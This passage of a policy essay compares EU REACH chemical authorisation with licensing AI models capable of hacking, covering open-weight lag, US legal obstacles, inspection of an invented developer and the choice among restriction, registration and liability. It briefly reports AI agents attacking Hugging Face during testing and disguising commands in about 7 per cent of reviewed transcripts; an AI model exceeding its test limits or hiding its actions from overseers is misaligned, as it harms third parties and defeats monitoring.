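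*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. One country can do little alone, because if the United States had banned the publication of open model weights, Ergo would not be available, but anyone could still download Kimi, which was closer to the frontier.

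Barry's estimate of six to seven months is the most relevant to a hacking licence. Like the other estimates, it compares open models with closed models that the public can use. Developers hold stronger models back, so the time between an ability first appearing and reaching open-weight models is probably longer.

This lag is a problem in the invented case, where Varnholt 4 was already on trial with 12 firms before 1 January 2028. If it was at the frontier then, open-weight models would match it by about July, but the authority decides on 1 November. By then, limiting access to ten firms would do little to stop criminals, who could download an equally good model, and would mostly hold back defenders. The permission should therefore list another event, an open-weight model exploiting as many programs as Varnholt 4. The authority would then have 30 days to decide whether more firms may have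 access. A licence would still matter for Varnholt's next, stronger model, so the authority should spend most of its effort on the newest systems.

### Where an authority could intervene

The table compares four points at which an authority could control a dangerous model.

| Point of control | What the authority can influence | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Large training runs, before the model exists | Efficient smaller models, further training of published weights, runs abroad |
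| Weight security | Theft by outsiders or staff | Harm from the developer's own use, weights that others publish |
| Hosted access | Who uses the model, for what and until when | Internal models, stolen copies, foreign services |
| Customer vetting | Which organisations get an account | Stolen accounts, dishonest employees, customers who switch to another model |

Controlling compute is the only one of these measures that works before there is a model to steal. Anderljung and colleagues suggested using a very large amount of training compute as a first filter for frontier models, though a small, efficient model like o1-mini can fall below that threshold. They excluded narrow models, even dangerous ones, from their definition and thought more targeted rules would suit them better. A small company that trains an open-weight model further for hacking would probably escape a compute filter, because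 further training takes far less compute than building the original model.

Securing a model's weights only stops people from stealing the model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on OpenAI's own systems, so securing the weights would not have prevented the attack.

Hosted access gives an authority the most control over everyday use, but the capability can still spread, because a rival can train its own model on the hosted model's answers. Vetting users limits who can try to misuse the hosted model.

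An authority would need all four measures. Compute reports help it learn which models exist, security keeps those models where they are, and hosting and vetting control how they are used. Even together, these measures do not cover a foreign developer that publishes its weights, and changing the application procedure would not fix that.

### Limits in American law

A US law of this kind would also have to survive in court. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines the legal risks for "approval regulation", which requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model. Mark and Scher think such a law could stand if Congress drafted it carefully.

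The First Amendment, which protects free speech, is one risk to a licensing system. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but probably not the weights, which are instructions to a machine. The Supreme Court has not ruled on either. If judges treated licensing as a restraint on speech, they could require clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court. They could also require the government to justify each refusal, which would conflict directly with the REACH rule that the applicant must prove its case.

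These safeguards are unnecessary if the law is "content-neutral", meaning it does not single out speech by topic or viewpoint. A ban on hacking models has a fair chance of qualifying, because the test counts successful break-ins, which are acts rather than speech. A ban covering biology would be harder to qualify, because Mark and Scher expect regulators to need filters that block text about weapons, and a court would examine those much more strictly. As a precaution, Congress could split the burden of proof, requiring developers to produce the evidence and officials to justify a refusal. That would protect the law against this challenge, but the public would again bear some of the risk when the evidence is uncertain.

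Mark and Scher see administrative law as the bigger obstacle. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to settle a question of major economic or political importance. Two years later, in *Loper Bright*, it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of their own powers. Mark and Scher find no existing agency with authority to restrict frontier models in general. The export controls that the government used against Anthropic in June 2026 concern foreign access, so they would be a weak basis for a domestic licensing system.

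Even with clear authority, an agency could be too slow. For an important rule, White House officials can take up to 90 days to review the proposal. The public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and a final review can take another 90. Together, these steps can take seven or eight months, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. The agency may also need separate approval to ask ten or more companies the same questions, and getting it can take up to 208 days. Open-weight models take about as long to catch up in cyber ability.

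Mark and Scher therefore want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from much of this procedure. Courts have accepted shortcuts before, for example when aviation officials needed to stop people they considered security risks from holding pilots' licences. But companies and the public use the comment period to point out mistakes, and an AI regulator that had chosen a bad threshold would need to hear about it. Congress could let new thresholds take effect at once and require the agency to invite comments within the following months.

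Courts cannot make information secret again either. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published a letter on the subject. A court order against releasing a model's weights would be just as useless once someone else had posted them.

### What an imperfect ban can still achieve

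A ban can be useful even if regulators don't catch every violator. Most of the companies that REACH inspectors visited had an authorisation, a pending application or an exemption, even though the penalties were often mild. Large AI developers are also easier to find than small plating shops, and they have more to lose.

Delay is useful in itself if defenders use the time. Suppose, to invent a figure, that security firms working at a steady pace need 12 months to repair a set of serious flaws. One way to measure the danger is to add up the months each flaw stays open while criminals have the tools to exploit it.

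| When each side gets a capable model | Danger, compared with the first row |
|---|---|
| Defenders and criminals at the same time | 100 per cent |
| Defenders at once, criminals after six and a half months | 21 per cent |
| Defenders after four months, criminals after six and a half | 63 per cent |

If defenders get a head start of slightly more than half the repair period, the danger falls by almost four-fifths, because fewer than half the flaws are left when criminals get the capability, and defenders are still closing them. Much of this benefit disappears if the authority takes four months to approve the defenders, and if nobody repairs anything during the head start, the ban only postpones the attacks. The calculation also overstates the ban's benefit in some respects, because programmers keep writing new flaws, many owners never install repairs, and some governments may have strong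 models from the start.

Once open-weight models match a banned capability, the ban mostly denies it to people who obey the ban. An authority should therefore give vetted defenders early access and judge a ban by what they get done before that point, as well as by how many offenders it catches.

### Inspecting Varnholt

Inspectors can check a good deal at Varnholt, because the model runs on machines they can visit. The checks below are invented.

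| Subject | What inspectors do | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Compare a digital fingerprint of the running weights with the one Varnholt filed | A second system that Varnholt has not declared |
| Copies | Visit every site that holds the weights and go through the access records | A copy that someone made before the records began |
| Computing power | Compare the chip-hours used with the jobs in the logs | Small amounts of hidden use |
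| Logs | Compare the model's transcripts with network records that it cannot alter | Misconduct that left no trace in either |
| Unreleased models | Ask for a list of training runs and interview engineers in private | Runs on rented machines abroad |
| Security firms | Arrive unannounced and match a sample of jobs to the system owners' written consent | Forged consent |

The logs need an independent check because models can falsify them. In the Hugging Face case, METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

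The check on computing power has limits too. Suppose Varnholt's machines used a million chip-hours in a quarter, and the logs record 970,000. The missing 3 per cent may be failed runs and maintenance, but it could also be 6,000 unlogged jobs if an average job takes five chip-hours. Inspectors should ask Varnholt to explain the difference, then test the explanation on a few days they choose.

Inspectors should visit all ten security firms. If each had a 26 per cent chance of breaking its conditions, the rate REACH inspectors found, the chance that all ten complied would be about 5 per cent. ECHA recommends that authorisations always identify who is responsible for each condition and are written in the languages of the countries where the substance is used. Varnholt's permission should do the same, so that no firm can say it was waiting for Varnholt to act.

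The inspectors also need legal powers. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits, at the company's invitation. They received more than a thousand transcripts but relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and the agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and the investigators acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders again. According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough investigation requires running the models involved, reading complete transcripts and interviewing staff. A statutory right to do these things would let inspectors work without worrying about whether companies would invite them back.

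It is much harder to find out what the other 50 firms do. The server logs show that they no longer use Varnholt 4, but one of them might have downloaded an equally good open-weight model. The draft entry bans supplying a hacking model and a developer's own use of one, but not a customer's use of a model from abroad. REACH would cover such use. Legislators could add it to the entry, but that would take the tool away from law-abiding testers while criminals kept it. A duty to register would be more sensible, because the authority would learn which firms run such models and could check how well those firms protect them.

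## Whether authorisation worked, and when another instrument does better

Inspectors can check whether a company has permission to use a chemical, but it is harder to find out whether requiring permission has protected anyone, because nobody can observe what European factories would have done without the rule.

Wirth and colleagues cautiously concluded from ten listings, ten applications and earlier research that the aims of authorisation "are generally achieved". They found that companies had become more aware of substances of very high concern and tended to avoid them where they could. But they chose their cases to show how the procedure handles different hazards and kinds of application. This is a good way to find faults in the procedure, but it provides only weak evidence of its effect because it includes no comparison with similar chemicals that were not listed. The study was finished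 in December 2020, before the Court of Justice annulled most of the chromium suppliers' authorisation and before some 230 further applications arrived.

### What happened to chromium

The best figures concern chromium(VI). According to ECHA's *Annex XV Restriction Report* (2025), the registered volume of the listed chromium(VI) substances fell by 40 per cent between 2010 and 2022, and the volume of chromium trioxide fell by about half. ECHA thinks authorisation contributed, but says the data make the cause difficult to establish. Some companies switched to alternatives or used less, while others closed their European operations. The EU added chromium trioxide to the Authorisation List only in April 2013, so part of the decline may have nothing to do with authorisation.

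ECHA also reports that authorisation has reduced workers' exposure to levels broadly in line with the advice of an EU workplace safety committee. For substances with no safe dose, the committee recommends an upper risk level of 4 extra cancers per 1,000 workers over a working life and a lower level of 4 per 100,000. ECHA's three sets of exposure data are inconsistent with one another.

| Source of the data | Sites | Extra cancer risk at the median site | Risk exceeded at one site in ten |
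|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' answers to ECHA's calls for evidence | 416 | 0.09 in 1,000 | 3.1 in 1,000 |
| Notifications by customers who rely on a supplier's authorisation | 1,026 | 0.13 in 1,000 | 4.2 in 1,000 |
| A supplier consortium's application, 2021–2023 | 268 | 1.5 in 1,000 | 17.8 in 1,000 |

ECHA's conclusion fits the companies' answers and, roughly, the notifications, but not the consortium's data. There the median risk is 16 times higher than in the companies' answers, and a tenth of the sites have a risk more than four times the upper level. The highest values in the notifications and the consortium's data imply a cancer risk above 100 per cent, which is impossible, so either some measurements are wrong or the formula does not work at such high exposures. ECHA considered the companies' answers plausible and relied on them, but acknowledged that the companies that replied might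 not be typical. All three sources describe recent exposure, so ECHA would also need comparable figures from before authorisation to show a fall.

Estimates in euros do not show whether authorisation worked either. ECHA puts the benefits to society of continuing permitted uses at €8.7 billion a year and the harm to health at €0.5 billion, but judging the system would mean comparing the harm it prevented with the cost of dossiers, new equipment, closures and officials' time.

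Critics of REACH authorisation can point to lead pigments that stayed on sale for almost seven years after their sunset date, and to ECHA's finding that applicants exaggerated the benefits of continued use in three-quarters of the cases covered by its early opinions. Industry can point to companies that waited years for an answer and could not plan investments in the meantime. These failures mostly concern how officials ran the procedure, and they are little evidence of how many companies changed their process because of it. Authorisation probably led companies to stop using chromium sooner where a substitute was ready, and improved safeguards at some plants, but the size of either effect is unknown.

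### Chemicals nobody applied to use

By June 2025 no company had applied to use 27 of the 59 substances on the Authorisation List, according to Doyle. Wirth and colleagues offer three explanations for such cases, and only the first would clearly be a success for authorisation. Companies may have found substitutes easily. Production may have moved abroad, in which case the chemical could still reach Europe in finished goods. Or hardly anyone in Europe may have been using the substance when the authorities listed it.

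The number of applications is zero in all three cases, so telling them apart takes other data:

| What happened | Use in the EU before listing | Use in the EU afterwards | Imports of goods made with the chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies switched | Substantial | Falls | Steady |
| Production moved abroad | Substantial | Falls | Rise |
| Hardly anyone used it | Very low | Very low | Steady |

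The last explanation is plausible for many of the 27, because almost half the substances on the Candidate List in 2020 had no producer or importer in the European Economic Area. Listing an unused chemical can still be worthwhile because it can deter companies from adopting it in place of another listed one, but this benefit doesn't show up in the statistics.

### From authorisation to restriction

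Officials had far too many applications for chromium(VI). In September 2023 the Commission asked ECHA to prepare a restriction to replace authorisation. Doyle summarises the Commission's view that authorisation was no longer the right way to protect health, encourage substitution, keep the EU market working or use resources well. RPA's *Restriction proposal on Chromium substances coming* quotes ECHA's warning that the expected chromium applications would exceed its committees' resources and affect their work on other hazardous chemicals.

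The European Commission widened the request in 2024 to cover related compounds, partly because users who switched to them would have continued to apply for authorisation. It also wanted evidence that removing chromium from the Authorisation List would not weaken protection.

ECHA's proposal, submitted on 11 April 2025, would ban the use of 13 chromium compounds unless a company meets two conditions. The use must belong to one of six categories: mixing the chemicals into products, plating plastic, plating metal, applying primers and similar coatings, other surface treatments, and a few specialised uses as an additive or process aid. The company must also keep workers' exposure and its emissions to air and water below fixed limits. ECHA assessed three sets of limits.

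| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in workplace air, metal plating | 5 µg per cubic metre | 1 µg | 0.5 µg |
| Limit in workplace air, plastic plating | 1 µg per cubic metre | 0.5 µg | 0.1 µg |
| Emissions to air | 2.5 kg a year | 0.25 kg | 0.025 kg |
| Companies already within the workplace limits | About 90 per cent | About 62 per cent | About 32 per cent |
| Companies that would close, relocate or try to switch | At most about 10 per cent | 14 per cent | 29 per cent |

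SEAC agreed a draft opinion in 2026, and companies could comment on it from 17 June to 17 August (EU Chemicals Platform, *Public consultation opens on a proposed EU restriction of hexavalent chromium*, 2026). In their final opinions, made public in December, both committees supported a restriction (Szombathy, *ECHA publishes opinion on chromium(VI) restriction proposal*, 2026). RAC wanted stricter conditions than ECHA had proposed, because it found too little evidence of a safe level. SEAC thought option 2 struck the best balance and anything stricter would probably be disproportionate. The Commission will decide with the member states.

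SEAC's preference is striking given the estimated costs and benefits. Freyr's *ECHA proposes EU-wide restrictions on chromium(VI) to safeguard public and worker health* gives the 2025 estimates as €314 million to €3.23 billion in costs over 20 years and €331 million to €1.07 billion in benefits. ECHA's separate figures for option 2 add up to the higher cost. If the higher benefit also belongs to option 2, its costs would be about three times its benefits. But almost four-fifths of that cost comes from companies that said they would close, relocate or switch. ECHA suspects that some of them would comply instead, since better equipment would cost them less than a tenth as much as those responses. The companies' forecasts have the same weakness as an applicant's account of how a refusal would affect it.

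None of this shows that restriction works better than authorisation, because ECHA calculated the restriction's effects as if authorisation had already ended. Its figures therefore compare the restriction with having neither rule.

### Who does the work under a restriction

A plater that applies for authorisation has to justify its own use, whereas for the restriction ECHA had to describe the risk across Europe, find limits that companies could meet and estimate what they would cost. It held two calls for evidence, and 675 of the roughly 2,000 companies that use chromium(VI) replied. About half the sites said they released none of it into water, but only about half of those gave evidence, such as a closed water system. ECHA used an average for the sites that gave no evidence, while an applicant for authorisation that cannot support such a claim risks losing its permission.

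In return, one procedure covers 2,000 companies. If each company applied for itself, ECHA's committees would need more than 34 years at their 2023 rate of 58 uses a year, even with one use per company and no renewals. The applications would cost €640 million, at an average of €320,000 each. Joint applications would reduce that total, but ECHA estimates that meeting option 2's workplace limits would cost only €160 million, not counting costs to companies that would stop using chromium, and money spent on extraction protects workers more directly than money spent on dossiers.

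A common limit works for chromium because the same device can measure the air in every plant. ECHA found that plants differ too much in size, equipment and process for it to prescribe common safeguards, so it proposed limits and left each company to find the cheapest way to meet them. Companies would still have to prove to inspectors that they comply, although Sagentia's *ECHA publishes its proposals for the restriction of chromium (VI) substances* (2025) notes that the draft does not say how they must measure exposure. The restriction would also end the unequal treatment of plants that applied before and after the deadline.

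The main loss is the pressure on companies to switch to safer alternatives. ECHA proposed a transition of 18 months and conceded that a period meant to promote substitution would have to exceed five years. A company that has just paid for better fume extraction has less reason to pay for a new process. Under option 2, only 4 per cent of companies would try to switch. A factory within the limits could keep plating bathroom taps with chromium trioxide even if a safer process were on sale. An applicant for authorisation would have to explain why it could not use that process. Firms that have already switched would find it harder to recover their investment, especially under option 1.

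Restriction can be slow too. In January 2023, five countries proposed restricting PFAS, a large family of very persistent fluorinated chemicals. The consultation drew more than 5,600 comments, according to de la Flor Tejero (2026) in *ECHA's update on the REACH restriction on PFAS*, and the five countries had to revise their report and assess eight more sectors. SEAC adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026, almost five and a half years after the countries had announced their intention (Blue Frog Scientific, *Universal PFAS Restriction*). PFAS uses that no other rule covers have stayed lawful in the meantime. Chromium users, by contrast, remain under authorisation until the chromium restriction applies, which ECHA assumed would be in 2028.

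### The abandoned revision of REACH

In October 2020 the European Commission announced a revision of REACH that was meant, among other things, to improve and simplify authorisation and restriction, according to the Council of the EU. The Commission postponed the proposal several times. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, rejected a first version on 26 September 2025. On 27 April 2026 Environment Commissioner Jessika Roswall told members of the European Parliament that there would be no proposal.

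Roswall argued that companies needed legal certainty and that this was the wrong time to reopen the law. The Commission will instead amend the annexes of REACH, which it can do without the Parliament acting as co-legislator. National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) concludes that changes to the authorisation procedure appear to have been dropped. The Commission can still move chromium from authorisation to restriction, because the Authorisation List and the list of restrictions are both annexes. It can therefore take substances out of a procedure that works badly for them more easily than it can fix the procedure.

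People disagree about why the revision failed. The chemical industry groups Cefic and VCI welcomed the decision and had cited global competition. Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026) reports that, by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory's count, members of the Commission had met industry 93 times and civil society 14 times. The count is good evidence of unequal access, but it can't show what the meetings changed. National Law Review puts more weight on pressure from member states, notably Germany, and from political parties. But member states' leaders had themselves called for a revision at the European Council in October 2025. They wanted it to make the industry more competitive, which is a different aim from finding and removing harmful chemicals sooner.

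### A rule for choosing

Wirth and colleagues suggested that authorities consider the number of users and the chances of substitution before putting a chemical on the Authorisation List. That idea can be extended to four instruments: authorisation, registration, restriction (here, a ban with listed exceptions) and liability, under which a company pays for harm after it occurs.

| Instrument | Number of applicants | Similarity of uses | Evidence | Harm |
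|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Any | Any | A court can trace the harm to its cause | Money can make it good, and the company has the money |
| Registration | Unknown or large | Unknown | Too weak to say what is dangerous | Small or slow enough to leave time to learn |
| Restriction | Large | Similar enough for common limits | Officials can set a limit and inspectors can measure it | Serious |
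| Authorisation | Few enough to decide on time | Different | The hazard is proven, but only applicants can show how well they control it | Serious or irreversible |

Legislators should first ask whether a company could repair the harm and pay for it. If so, liability may be enough. If not, legislators should ask whether anyone can yet say what is dangerous. They face a choice between restriction and authorisation only once the hazard is proven, and that choice depends on how many companies would apply and how similar their uses are.

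For chromium, the rule favours restriction, because about 2,000 companies use it in a few similar ways. Liability would fail, since lung cancer can appear decades after exposure and may have other causes. Authorisation suits trichloroethylene better, because the Commission granted only 13 first authorisations for it, for uses as different as purifying a raw material for nylon and making beta-cyclodextrin from starch. Only one company applied for authorisation of lead pigments in paint, but competitors already sold safer pigments for the same purposes, so a plain ban would have been quicker.

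Two situations do not fit the table. In the first, many companies may use a substance in ways that differ too much for common limits. Officials should then group the uses they can and require applications for the rest. If they still can't handle all the applications, they have to hire more staff or ban the remaining uses. In the second, the possible harm is irreversible but the evidence for it is weak. Registration alone would then be reckless, and under authorisation applicants would have to disprove a danger nobody has defined. A reasonable compromise is to require testing before release and allow officials to stop a release when a test gives a warning, though this will miss dangers that nobody thought to test for.

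To apply the rule, officials also need to forecast the number of applicants, which they got badly wrong for chromium. Registering users first would give them a count. The law should also let them change instruments in less than five years if the count is wrong.

### Drug approval, registration and liability for AI

In the AI debate, the usual template for a licence is the approval of medicines. A drug company runs trials in stages, and the regulator decides from the results whether it may sell the drug. Daniel Carpenter, who has written a history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Carson Ezell examined the comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They saw four ways in which it fits AI poorly: the regulated product is hard to define, the possible harms are deeply uncertain, risks can spread, and many actors share the work of building and using a model.

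Some of these objections to a REACH-style licence are stronger than others. Listing a measurable capability partly defines the product. Uncertainty about harms is more serious, because nobody can run a trial of a catastrophe the way researchers test a drug for side effects in volunteers. That is a good reason to license only capabilities that tests can measure, such as hacking, and to use registration and testing for the rest. The spread of risks makes control more urgent, but one developer's licence cannot contain a model that others have copied. Where many actors are involved, one holder's licence does not cover everyone who adapts the model later.

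*Certified Safe* (2024), by Cole Salvador, proposed a system modelled on drug approval for only the largest AI projects. A developer would need one approval before large-scale training and another before deployment. Salvador expected problems with developers deploying without approval, unreliable tests, and screening out safe models before they enter the process. REACH does this screening through its list of substances that need authorisation, and a cheap capability test could do the same for AI. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 strengthens the case for requiring an approval earlier than deployment, because OpenAI's agents did the damage during testing. Approval before training could have included conditions on how to isolate the tests. However, a developer cannot prove before training what a model will be able to do, so at that stage the authority can judge only the developer's precautions.

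Registration requires much less of developers than authorisation. In 2023, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly called for a national registry of large AI models. A registry would tell the government which models exist and who is responsible for them, and it can operate long before anyone agrees on a safety standard. It would also provide the count that the choice of instrument depends on. But a dangerous model remains lawful once its developer has registered it. An AI registry should require developers to describe their customers and those customers' tasks, as well as the model, to avoid the vague descriptions of use in REACH registrations.

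Liability costs the public little in advance and leaves developers free to choose their safeguards. It works badly for rare, very large losses, because a developer cannot pay more than it owns. In Varnholt's invented case, rare €20 billion attacks bring the average cost of a misuse to about €220 million. Even if courts traced every misuse to its model, a developer with assets of €5 billion would pay an average of only about €70 million per misuse, and the victims would bear the other two-thirds of the cost. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, if insurers were willing to cover such a loss.

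Applied to AI, the rule gives a different answer for each group:

| Case | What decides it | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier developer offering a hacking model | About five developers, different safeguards, a measurable capability, possibly irreversible harm | Authorisation |
| Security firms using that model on the developer's servers | Many firms doing similar work, with logs that inspectors can check | Common conditions, as in a restriction |
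| Small companies adapting open-weight models for hacking | Perhaps hundreds, with copies that nobody can recall | Restriction: no supply above the threshold outside listed exceptions |
| A new capability that nobody can measure yet | Weak evidence, unknown uses | Registration, a duty to test and a power to stop a release |
| Faulty code or bad advice from an ordinary model | Enormous numbers of users, mostly repairable harm | Liability |

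Small companies are the hardest case. A restriction spares the authority from handling hundreds of applications, but it works for chromium partly because an inspector can visit a plating plant and measure the air. A company that adapts a published model on rented machines is harder to find, and if it publishes the result, a fine will not remove the copies others have downloaded.
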